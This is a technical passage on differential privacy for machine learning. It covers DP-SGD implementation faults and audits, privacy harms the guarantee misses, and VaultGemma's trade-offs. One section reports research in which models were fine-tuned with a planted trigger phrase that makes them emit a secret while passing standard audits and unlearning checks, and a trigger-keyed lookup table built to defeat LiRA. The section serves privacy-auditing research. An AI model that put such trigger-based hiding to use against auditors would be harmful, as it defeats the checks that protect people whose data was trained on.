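Shuffling hides a record less well than Poisson sampling. It uses every record exactly once per epoch, whereas under Poisson sampling a record has about a 37% chance of missing a whole epoch. Equal lot sizes also let an attacker use the other records to find the target's lot. Suppose each lot has 100 examples, the target adds +1 to the sum, and every other example adds −1. The target's lot then sums to −98 and every other lot to −100. If an empty record replaces the target, its lot sums to −99. One lot stands out in both cases, so the attacker only has to tell −98 from −99. Under Poisson sampling, lot sizes would vary by about ten examples either way, which would hide the odd lot.

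Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared the methods over one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding or removing a record would make the lots unequal in size, so they replaced the target record with an empty one that has no gradient.

| σ | Poisson sampling | Shuffling | Fixed order, no shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ε below 1.96 | ε above 10.994 | ε about 10.997 |
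| 1.3 | ε below 0.031 | ε above 0.26 | – |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling is barely better than leaving the data in a fixed order. Although shuffling can be worse than Poisson sampling, it needs a smaller δ when ε is large enough, because a Poisson-sampled record can appear in several lots of the same epoch.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then audited the settings of two published projects, one on images and one on language models. The image team had stated that it shuffled, and the language team's code used PyTorch's default data loader, which also shuffles. In two-thirds of 101 settings, the audited ε was substantially above the claimed one. These are some of the widest gaps:

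| Dataset | Claimed ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |

The attacker in these audits sets every gradient in the dataset, so the numbers don't measure what the published models leak about real people. In a test on clothing images at a claimed ε of 1, a weaker attacker, who set the target's gradient and one more in each lot, reached 3.46 when lots held 100 examples but only 0.96 when they held 1,000. An attacker who set only the target's gradient never exceeded the claimed ε. The claims are still false, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker, but an outsider would probably find it hard to exploit the difference.

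Careless shuffling leaks more than a full shuffle. When a dataset doesn't fit in memory, some programs shuffle only within a small buffer. With a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 0.29 at a claimed 0.1, compared with 0.09 for a full shuffle. Other programs cut the data into lots and then shuffle the lots, so the same records always stay together, and this raised the measured ε to 1.00. The team found this order in 290 public code files and the correct order in about 10,800, though all of this code was for ordinary, non-private training.

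The straightforward remedy is to use Poisson sampling, which Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, supports. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reported no known use of it on a massive dataset. Capping the size of the Poisson batches is a compromise, but it changes the procedure again and needs its own privacy accounting. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) provides that accounting, and the resulting guarantee depends on the number of records in the dataset.

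### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by a fixed number, L. But many programs divide by the actual size of the lot, or by the expected size nq, which they calculate from the private dataset. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that either choice can break the stated guarantee.

Suppose n is 60,000 and q is 0.01. The program divides by 600, or by 600.01 if the dataset has one more record. The noise is divided too, so the extra record shrinks it by one part in 60,000. Nobody could see this in a single weight, but every weight receives its own noise, so an attacker who sees the updates of a large model can measure the typical size of the noise very precisely.

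The simplest case is one where no example has any gradient, so that each update consists of noise alone. For a model with d trained weights and T steps, the attacker then plays approximately the bell-curve guessing game with

μ = √(2dT) / n

The noise multiplier σ does not appear in this formula. More noise doesn't help, because the attacker is measuring the noise itself. The sampling rate doesn't appear either, so the leak exists at every q. (Wang and colleagues prove an actual violation only for q = 1. Below that, they show that the guarantee they can derive is weaker than the claimed one.)

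In some of their cases, an attacker who misses half of the members has a false-positive rate below 20%, although the claimed guarantee implies a rate above 40%. They also audited four published training methods (DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage), and all four leaked more than claimed. The audits covered a single step and compared datasets of four and five records. With more than 20,000 weights and n = 4, the formula gives a μ of at least 50, so a violation was practically certain. The audits confirm that the fault exists but don't show how much it matters for a hospital. The original code for three of the four methods used versions of Opacus with other divisors, so the team ran those methods on a version chosen to match the published descriptions.

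The history of Opacus explains the confusion. According to the team's table, versions 0.12 and 0.13 divided by the actual lot size, versions 0.14 and 0.15 by nq, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 by nq rounded down to a whole number. (The paper's introduction dates the rounding to version 1.5, but its own experiments treat version 1.0 as rounding too.)

Rounding down usually removes the problem. At q = 0.005, the divisor changes only once in every 200 records. In between, neighbouring datasets have the same divisor, and Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee then holds. But at 140,199 records the divisor is 700, and at 140,200 it is 701. That is a change of one part in 700, far larger than without rounding, so n in the formula becomes about 700. For the two model sizes in the paper, the attacker's accuracy at even odds comes to:

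| Trained weights | 60,000 records, divisor nq, 10,000 steps | 140,199 or 140,200 records, nq rounded down, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 26,010 | 58% | 99% |
| 1,485,217 | 92% | almost 100% |

The guarantee on paper would limit this accuracy to about 55% in the first case (σ = 4, q = 0.01) and to 50.1% in the second (σ = 10).

Dividing by nq is a fault only under the add/remove definition of neighbouring datasets. If neighbours differ by replacing a record, n is the same for both, so the divisor reveals nothing. However, a developer can't switch definitions and keep the reported ε, because replacement doubles the sensitivity. Even under add/remove, dividing by nq reveals only the number of records. A hospital that publishes its exact number of patients has already disclosed this, and should report an ε for replacement anyway.

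A fixed public divisor solves the problem. Its exact value hardly matters, since the developer can adjust the learning rate to compensate. The developer should also set q without looking at n. In Opacus 1.5.4, users can already avoid the division by setting the loss reduction to "sum" instead of the default "mean".

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) notes that a report of the issue had been open for more than two years and that Opacus remained unpatched. According to that report, the accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 on a small dataset while an audit measured about 2.5, but the accounting was tight for large datasets. Wang and colleagues disagree, and the calculation above supports them, at least for sizes where the rounded divisor changes.

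### One example in many gradients

Honest code breaks the guarantee if it uses batch normalization, a common layer in image models. The layer rescales each example's values using the mean and spread of the whole batch. An answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Why BatchNorm layer is not compatible with DP-SGD* explains that removing one example therefore also changes the gradients of the others, an effect malicious code can produce on purpose.

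In a lot of 600, one record can affect 599 other gradients, so by the earlier formula the sum can shift by up to 1,199C. Another thread, *Opacus' Problem with Batch Norm vs TFP*, puts the sensitivity at the lot size times C and calls even that a gross overestimate of the actual effect. But nobody has proved a useful smaller limit, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. The batch norm layer also usually stores running averages of the training data in the finished model, without any noise.

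This fault is easy to detect because Opacus raises an error when a model contains such a layer. Opacus also includes a tool that replaces incompatible parts. Normalizing each image separately is safe.

### A claim that an audit disproved

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the open-source code of a new private training method that appeared to perform remarkably well and had a claimed ε of 0.21 on MNIST. They trained many models with and without a planted image, and the difference between the two groups showed with 99.99999999% confidence that ε was at least 2.79. Cebere and colleagues cite the case as an example of an incorrect sensitivity calculation.

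The audit succeeded because the error was very large. If the true ε had been 0.4, the claim would still have been false, but proving that would have required a nearly perfect attack. An audit also can't show which line of the program is wrong.

### Random numbers and rounding

Predictable noise is a worse fault than predictable lots. According to an answer in *Cryptographically Secure RNG in Opacus*, if only the lots are predictable, the algorithm remains differentially private but loses the benefit of sampling. In the earlier run with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, a record is in about 100 lots. An attacker who knows which ones can ignore the other updates. This gives μ = √100/4 = 2.5 and raises the attacker's accuracy from 55% to 89%.

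The same thread explains why libraries differ. Opacus uses a cryptographically secure random number generator both to generate the noise and to sample the lots, but TensorFlow, which Google's TensorFlow Privacy runs on, had no built-in secure generator.

The proof assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so even perfectly random noise is restricted to certain values. Suppose a computer could only produce noise in multiples of 0.3. A count of 10 could then come out as 10.3 or 10.6, and a count of 11 as 10.4 or 10.7, but no result would be possible for both. A single output would reveal whether the true count was 10 or 11, however wide the noise. Real computers work with far finer steps, but similar gaps remain in the last digits. Mironov showed in 2012 that attackers can exploit these gaps when Laplace noise is generated in the usual way.

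The standard fix is to round the true value to a grid and draw the noise in whole multiples of the grid spacing, so that both datasets can produce the same results. Against DP-SGD, an attack of this kind would need the exact digits of the updates, so someone who only queries the finished model would probably fail.

### Tuning that no ε includes

Developers often try many settings but report only the ε of the best run. Suppose the hospital tries 100 settings, each with an ε of about 0.95 like the earlier run, and uses public X-rays to pick the best model. Composition over all 100 runs gives a total ε of more than 13. If the hospital instead ranks the models by their exact accuracy on its own patients, that total doesn't cover the ranking.

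The actual privacy loss can be much smaller, because the hospital publishes one model rather than a hundred. Papernot and Steinke (2021) proved in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* that tuning adds only modestly to the privacy loss if every run is itself private, the number of runs is random, and only the best model is released. A developer who tries settings until the results look good meets at most the first of these conditions. Tuning on public data that resembles the private data avoids the added privacy loss altogether.

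### Replaying a program on neighbouring data

Cebere and colleagues built a tool that finds faults in the code without attacking the finished model. The tool runs a program on a small dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and makes each noisy step return its recorded output. Everything the program computes from those outputs should be the same in both runs. If something differs, private data has reached it without going through a noisy step.

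The tool also compares the inputs to each noisy step. In the team's example, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. The input is 6 with three records and 8 with four. This difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, so the test fails and identifies the step. When the noisy step itself is untrusted, a slower version of the tool runs that step many times on both inputs and estimates its privacy loss statistically.

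The team examined 12 open-source libraries, most of them for statistics or synthetic data rather than neural networks, and reported 13 violations. Many came from ordinary coding mistakes. SmartNoise removed extreme values from its data but then calculated from the original, so one outlier could shift the result by any amount. In Synthcity, one combination of settings reduced the noise to zero. MOSTLY AI's engine ran two noisy calculations on the same column but counted only one against the privacy budget. The original research code for the JAM algorithm used the correct sensitivity of 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library used a value that was too low.

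Logistic regression in Diffprivlib, IBM's library, took the list of possible classes from the training data. If a hospital used it and only one patient had a certain rare disease, the model would list that disease as a possible diagnosis only if that patient was in the training data. The fault in Opacus was that it calculated a divisor from the size of the dataset.

The team found no violations in JAX-Privacy, OpenDP, PipelineDP or the clustering tool in Google's library, but those results cover only the datasets and settings it tested. The count of 13 is also incomplete, because the team stopped examining each implementation after finding one fault.

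Most of the libraries tested with infinite or invalid numbers, including Opacus, crashed or let these values through to the output. An invalid number can get past clipping because the check for whether it is larger than the clipping threshold C returns false. Only Google's library handled such inputs correctly throughout.

### Which check finds which fault

Formal verification goes further than testing. The developer writes the program in a language that tracks sensitivity, and a proof checker rejects the program if the noise is too small for even one possible dataset. Cebere and colleagues explain that few developers do this because it means learning an unfamiliar language and rewriting existing software. They recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which track sensitivity automatically and let developers assemble a program from vetted parts.

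| Fault | Code test | Audit by attack | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling reported as Poisson sampling | Yes, if it checks how lots form | Only with a strong attacker | Yes, if the proof includes sampling |
| Divisor calculated from private data | Yes, by replay | Mainly on tiny datasets | Yes, if the proof treats n as private |
| Batch normalization | Yes, by checking the layers | Sometimes | Yes |
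| Wrong sensitivity or too little noise | Yes, on the cases tested | If the error is large | Yes |
| Predictable random numbers | Review of the generator | Rarely | No, if the proof assumes ideal randomness |
| Gaps in the last digits | Rarely | Only with an attack designed for them | Only if the proof covers computer arithmetic |
| Uncounted tuning | No | Only by repeating the whole search | Only if the program includes the search |

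A replay test takes little computing power, so a developer can run it after every change to the code. It would probably miss the mismatch between shuffling and Poisson sampling, because it checks what enters each noisy step, not how the lots were drawn. Most such cases can be caught by also checking the lot sizes, since a program that always produces lots of exactly the same size isn't using Poisson sampling. No such test exists for uncounted tuning, because the evidence is in runs that the developer may have deleted. The hospital therefore has to log every run on its patients' data from the start.

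## Harms the guarantee does not cover

Patients can still be harmed even if the hospital has avoided all of these faults, so that its program matches the proof and its stated ε is correct. A patient's secrets may appear in many records or in somebody else's, and some harms don't depend on the patient's records at all.

### What counts as one record

Language models usually train on sequences, which are passages of text up to a fixed length. A long discharge letter may fill several sequences, so a guarantee for each sequence is weaker than one for each document. A patient may have dozens of letters, so a guarantee for each document is weaker than one for each person.

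Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) say in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that most research on private language models has protected single sequences. This protects people unevenly when some have written far more than others. In the paper's training data, emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender had written two records, the average was 13.2, and one sender had written 5,049.

The earlier run, with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, has an ε of about 0.95 per example at δ = 10⁻⁵. If one patient wrote 20 of the examples, the group formula gives that patient an ε of 19 and a δ above 1,000, so the guarantee is meaningless. The bell-curve guessing game is more informative. A single example gives the attacker a μ of about 0.25, and 20 examples that all push the weights in the same direction give about 5. This raises the attacker's accuracy at even odds from 55% to 99%. Twenty emails on different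 subjects would probably expose the patient less, but the proof must hold even if they don't.

The group formula is so pessimistic because it uses only ε and δ and ignores how DP-SGD works. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) developed a tighter calculation for DP-SGD. A later summary, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), reports that with this calculation a person's ε grows almost in proportion to their number of examples, rather than exponentially as with the generic group formula.

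The hospital can also change the algorithm to sample patients instead of examples. For each sampled patient, the program averages the gradients of their examples and clips the average to length C. All of a patient's text then moves the sum by at most C, and the usual privacy accountant gives an ε per person. However, the signal is weaker. If a lot of 600 examples comes from 30 patients, the sum contains 30 clipped gradients instead of 600, while the noise stays the same.

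Alternatively, the hospital can keep sampling examples, limit how many each patient contributes, and add enough noise to protect all of a patient's examples together. Ganesh and Charles found that the median number of examples per person works well as the limit. For the Enron emails, that would be two per sender, which would discard at least 84% of the records. In their tests on a model with 350 million weights, sampling people usually gave better results than sampling examples, and both methods beat the pretrained model.

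### One secret in many records

The same arithmetic applies when one secret appears in 20 records, whoever wrote them. Che and colleagues calculated exact limits on how much copies of a record can raise their memorization score, which runs from 0 to 1. Under pure DP at ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.05 for one copy and 0.63 for 20.

Repetition also increases leakage in practice. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times each, then prompted the models with the text that came before each one. Without DP, LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of those that appeared five times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced 7.7% at 20 copies and 61.7% at 50. Clipping without noise was an unreliable defence, and in Gemma-3-1B it raised the rate at 50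 copies to 83.3%.

With DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, four models reproduced none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts. The proof doesn't explain this result, since at four copies the group formula already gives a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. The private models also did worse at their ordinary tasks, so they may have leaked less partly because they learned less. The team also used simple attacks, taking either the model's most likely answer or ten random ones. The result is encouraging for anyone who can't remove every duplicate, but it doesn't guarantee protection for repeated secrets.

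### Text that belongs to several people

Even a per-person guarantee does not cover what other people write about someone. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later tells Charlie about the divorce. This guarantee compares training with and without everything Alice wrote. Bob's messages are in the data both times, so a model can learn about the divorce from them without violating Alice's guarantee.

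A guarantee that covers each person's own text doesn't protect people whose secrets appear only in text that others wrote. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague, though she didn't work at Enron. Other secrets are shared by many people. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for a year before publishing. Hiding the subject of their emails would require a guarantee for the whole group, and even at ε = 0.1 per person, the ε for a group of 300 would be 30. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help much either, because the journalists put the same secret in different words.

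Brown and colleagues accept the theorem, but say that DP protects a person's privacy only as much as withholding that person's data would, which is useful for a search history but not for a conversation. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public. A user could then fine-tune a personal copy on private messages, as long as nobody else uses that copy.

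A partial answer is to treat an email as belonging to everyone who sent or received it. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the text of emails that one person sent or received. This covers Bob's question about custody, because Alice received it. To train under this definition, the program picks a subset of the emails in which nobody sent or received more than k, then calculates the privacy guarantee for groups of k emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard (NP-hard), so they use a greedy method that favours emails with few recipients.

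This definition protects what people wrote but not who wrote to whom, since the two datasets it compares have the same senders and recipients. It also doesn't protect the person Bob writes about in his message to Charlie, a problem that Brown and colleagues anticipated. Ganesh and colleagues leave open whom an email belongs to, so a company could add anyone the text mentions. But if Bob writes only "she's getting a divorce", the company would have to work out whose secret the sentence contains, and DP was attractive partly because it avoided that problem.

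The objection therefore seems right about what a company may promise its users. It is a much weaker argument against using DP, because Brown and colleagues agree that training a model with DP leaves users better off than training the same model without it.

### Conclusions about groups

DP also permits conclusions that don't depend on a person's own record, like the insurer's conclusion about smokers in the earlier example. In a dispute over the 2020 US census, Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the 2010 data, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that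 the predictions rest on a statistical relationship between surnames, places and ethnicity. The prediction could change if a voter moved across the country, even though the voter's ethnicity would not. They argued that calling this a privacy violation would make all science a privacy attack. Kifer and colleagues likewise warn that judging privacy by comparing an attacker's beliefs before and after a release would count every useful finding as a violation.

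A hospital can distinguish such an inference from a leak by comparing patients inside and outside the training data, as Ronaghi and colleagues did. If the model predicts HIV status from prescriptions equally well for both groups, patient-level differential privacy isn't meant to prevent the prediction, whatever the value of ε. An insurer could still use the prediction to turn people away, and only restrictions on who may use the model, and for what, would prevent that.

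### Records that reveal each other

Facts about a small group are harder to separate from facts about its members. Kifer and Machanavajjhala raised this problem in 2011, in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. Suppose Bob lives with nine relatives, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. A clinic publishes the number of cases at their address with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. A result of 10 or more multiplies the odds that Bob is infected by e^(10 × 0.5), or 148. That would take an attacker from 50% to 99.3% sure that Bob is ill, although ε = 0.5 for one person seems to cap that belief at 62%.

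Bob's record contributes very little to the attacker's confidence. If he had never visited the clinic, the number would have been 0 or 9, and a high enough result would still have left the attacker 98.9% sure.

Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* presents such cases as a weakness of DP. In the comments, Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, objected to what the underlying paper said DP assumes about the data. The definition assumes nothing about how records are related, because it covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. But correlation does undermine a conclusion people like to draw from the guarantee, that nobody can learn Bob's secret if his record has little influence. The 62% limit holds only for an attacker who already knows the other nine records.

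Public facts can help an attacker remove some of the noise from published counts. If everyone knows that 40 wards have equal numbers of cases, an attacker can average the 40 noisy counts and get much closer to the true number. *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* discusses this criticism.

The clinic could protect the family by making the household its unit of privacy. With ten times the noise, the published number would raise the attacker's belief to at most 62%. Researchers at Princeton CITP propose an alternative called dependent differential privacy, a variant of the definition for related records. It suits data whose links are well understood, such as family trees. For free text, somebody would first have to specify which records depend on which, and the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that description.

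### Secrets that are easy to guess

How well DP protects a secret depends on how easy the secret was to guess beforehand, as the earlier PIN example showed. Che and colleagues turned this into a rule for deciding when a guarantee is enough.

Their rule measures a secret by its min-entropy, H. If the attacker's best single guess succeeds with probability p, then H = −log₂(p) bits. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits. With m guesses and no model, the attacker succeeds with probability at most m · 2^(−H). Under pure ε-DP the model can multiply this by at most e^ε, so to keep the risk at or below τ it is enough that

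e^ε · m · 2^(−H) ≤ τ

or, after taking logarithms,

H ≥ ε · log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ)

This works for every distribution of secrets and every way of prompting the model, for any τ up to one half. For a maximum risk of 1%, the secret needs this many bits:

| ε | One guess | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 24.8 |

The guarantee therefore protects a random PIN against one guess at ε = 2 but not at ε = 8. A random ten-digit number, with 33.2 bits, passes the test at every setting in the table. If a secret fails, some algorithm with the same ε would reveal it, at least when all its values are equally likely. The guarantee alone therefore can't rule out a leak, though DP-SGD itself might not cause one.

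Many medical secrets can never have enough min-entropy to pass the test. Whether a patient has HIV is a yes-or-no question, so the answer has at most one bit of min-entropy, and often less because an attacker can use other facts to guess better than chance. The min-entropy must also account for everything the attacker knows, including the other training records. If those records include a message in which Bob tells Charlie about Alice's divorce, the divorce has practically no min-entropy left.

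DP-SGD has a nonzero δ, which is added to the limit on the attacker's chance of success. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and a target of 1%, this hardly changes the table, but the guarantee can't certify a risk below δ for any secret, however long. Repetition is a bigger problem. With five copies of a secret at ε = 2, the group formula raises δ from 10⁻⁵ to 3.4%, so it can't certify a 1% risk for a secret of any length.

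Guessable secrets also make poor canaries for testing whether a model leaks its training data. Che and colleagues trained a model with DP at ε = 4 on data containing planted secrets, then tried to guess the secrets without using the model. They guessed 32.1% of the secrets whose min-entropy was below the threshold for a 10% risk, and none of the 39 above it. An auditor who recovers an easily guessed canary may therefore not have found a leak.

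### Leaks that common audits miss

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and pass a model that leaks. Many audits check whether the model's loss on a record's own text is suspiciously low, but an attacker may get the same text out with an unrelated prompt.

Che and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B without DP. They planted a trigger phrase followed by a secret and left out the document the secret belonged to. The models reproduced the secret word for word in at least 98% of attempts when given the trigger, but never when given the opening of the secret's own document. The best of five common audits detected only 8% to 23% of secrets that were one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) long, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected nearly all 16-token secrets. LiRA, a stronger attack that trains comparison models, detected secrets of every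 length.

The team then built a system that even LiRA couldn't detect, using an unmodified model and a lookup table that returns the secret when someone enters the trigger. For any other input, the system behaves exactly like a model that never saw the secret, so LiRA did no better than chance. A dishonest company could do this because it controls how the model is served, but an outsider who adds a few training documents could not.

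Deletion requests have the same weakness. The researchers made models "unlearn" a document until the models passed a standard check for forgetting its contents. The trigger still produced the secret every time in three of four tests, and 81% of the time in the fourth. The retained training data still contained the trigger documents, so unlearning helped preserve the leak.

A correct DP guarantee covers all prompts, including triggers the auditor doesn't know about. It doesn't cover a lookup table someone adds after training, because the table uses the raw record again.

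### Data outside the private training run

The ε of private fine-tuning doesn't cover the pretraining data or anything people give the model later. If a doctor pastes a letter into the chatbot, whoever runs it receives the whole letter. If the software searches the hospital's files and adds matching documents to the prompt, the model can copy from them word for word. Neither case counts as post-processing, because both give the model records that didn't pass through the noisy training steps. Access controls have to protect those records.

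In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini warn that private fine-tuning could even lead people to share more data. It works best with large pretrained models, which people can't run on their own devices, so they have to send their data to a cloud company. They note that the models researchers were fine-tuning privately were 100 to 10,000 times larger than a phone model with about 25 million weights, but that small models have since improved.

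### The dispute over public pretraining data

The main objection in *Position* is to the sensitive material in "public" pretraining data. For example, a researcher may put their phone number on a paper so that readers can call about it, and people may upload things about others who never wanted them online. ImageNet, a standard image dataset, contains nudity and pictures of children.

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini accept that the guarantee for the fine-tuning data is precise, but they object to calling the resulting model "privacy-preserving". If it leaks somebody's details from the pretraining data, the only possible explanation is that nobody considered those details worth protecting. They fear such cases would make people distrust DP even where it works well, such as in a census.

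The usual reply is that private training needs public data to be useful, and the figures in *Position* itself support this. On ImageNet, the best private model without pretraining reached 39.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while one pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1. For language models, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from private fine-tuning. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) studies why private training depends so heavily on public pretraining.

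Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that such tests overstate how well the method works. All ten categories in CIFAR-10 also appear in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats and aeroplanes before private training begins. Medical images may be less like the pretraining data. Without fine-tuning, BASIC-L, a model trained on web images, got 59.6% on a medical dataset called PCam, barely better than guessing. Tramèr and his colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may close some of the gap.

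The hospital also has a narrower defence. If the pretrained model is already public, an attacker can query it directly, and a privately fine-tuned version probably exposes little more of the web data. The publisher of the pretrained model is then responsible for that exposure, but the hospital still can't justify calling its own model private without saying whose data is protected. A more accurate description would be "fine-tuned on our patients' notes at ε = 2 per patient, from a model pretrained on web text without differential privacy".

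*Position* suggests pretraining only on carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented. Brown and colleagues doubt that consent can work for text, because even experts only partly understand the risks and one person's messages contain other people's secrets. Google instead pretrained VaultGemma from scratch with a per-sequence DP guarantee. That guarantee doesn't cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without DP, it reproduced 45.8% of the email addresses and phone numbers that appeared 50 times.

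## What the guarantee costs and how ε is chosen

VaultGemma is a language model trained entirely with differential privacy, but it is much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records with DP-SGD faces the same trade-off. A smaller ε protects patients better but requires more noise, which lowers accuracy, so in practice the hospital chooses ε based on how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

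### Why large batches and large datasets help

Clipping shrinks the gradients of the examples that the model handles worst, which are often those it could learn most from. Noise pushes every weight at random in every step. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σC however many examples the lot contains, but the update uses the average. Dividing the sum by the lot size L also divides the noise:

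noise in the average gradient = σC / L

In the earlier run with 60,000 examples, lots of 600, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, if C is 1, the noise in each weight's average gradient has a standard deviation of 4/600, or about 0.0067. In a model with a million weights, the noise then has a length of about √1,000,000 × 0.0067 = 6.7, whereas the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way.

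Other lot sizes need a different σ for the same guarantee. These values follow from the leading term of the moments accountant, for the same number of steps and nearly the same ε:

| Examples | Lot size | σ needed | Noise per weight | Total length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 60 | At least 0.7 | At least 0.012 | At least 12 |
| 60,000 | 600 | 4 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |
| 60,000 | 6,000 | 39 | 0.0066 | 6.6 |
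| 600,000 | 6,000 | 4 | 0.00067 | 0.67 |

Increasing the lot size from 60 to 600 cuts the noise nearly in half. Increasing it again to 6,000 reduces the noise by almost nothing, because each record is then in ten times as many lots and σ has to rise about tenfold to compensate. In the last row the dataset also has ten times as many patients, so q is still 0.01 and the noise falls to a tenth. The hospital needs ten times as much computation for this, but the additional patients are harder to get.

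*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that per-example gradients also take extra memory and time. With a library as fast as JAX-Privacy, they are no longer the main source of overhead, and large batches usually add far more.

### Scaling laws for private training

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked them out for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise levels, then used a privacy accountant to predict the results for other batch sizes and values of ε. They assumed that each person contributes one sequence.

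A private model should be much smaller than an ordinary one and be trained on far more text. With a compute budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice for non-private training is about 20 tokens per weight, while for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight.

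More computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million weights. To lower the loss much further, a developer needs data from more people or a larger ε.

McKenna and colleagues write that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference. Yet the best ratio of training text to model size at ε = 1,000 was closer to the ratio at ε = 1 than to the ratio for non-private training. A developer who accepts a guarantee too weak to be useful may therefore still face much of the disadvantage of a useful one.

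The suggested setup for a model with a billion weights is data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments was smaller, and the experiments used BERT, which learns to fill in missing words rather than continue a text.

### VaultGemma

Google released a private model of that size in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it has 1 billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with σ of about 0.614 and an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. To make such large batches feasible, the team shortened the sequences and processed 64 smaller batches for every update.

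With C = 1, the noise per weight was 0.614/517,989, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the noise vector over a billion weights had a length of about 0.04. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024 sequences, the length would have been 19. The model read about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, which is well within the range that the scaling laws recommend.

Google reached ε = 2, where the scaling laws had suggested 10, and the unit of privacy probably explains much of the difference. Google's guarantee covers a sequence, and its training collection of 13 trillion tokens is enough for about 13 billion of them, whereas the scaling-law estimate was for a billion people. But one person may have written many of those sequences. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the group formula gives ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.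 Sinha and McKenna (2025) agree in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that a per-user guarantee is better when it's clear whose data is whose.

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
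|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

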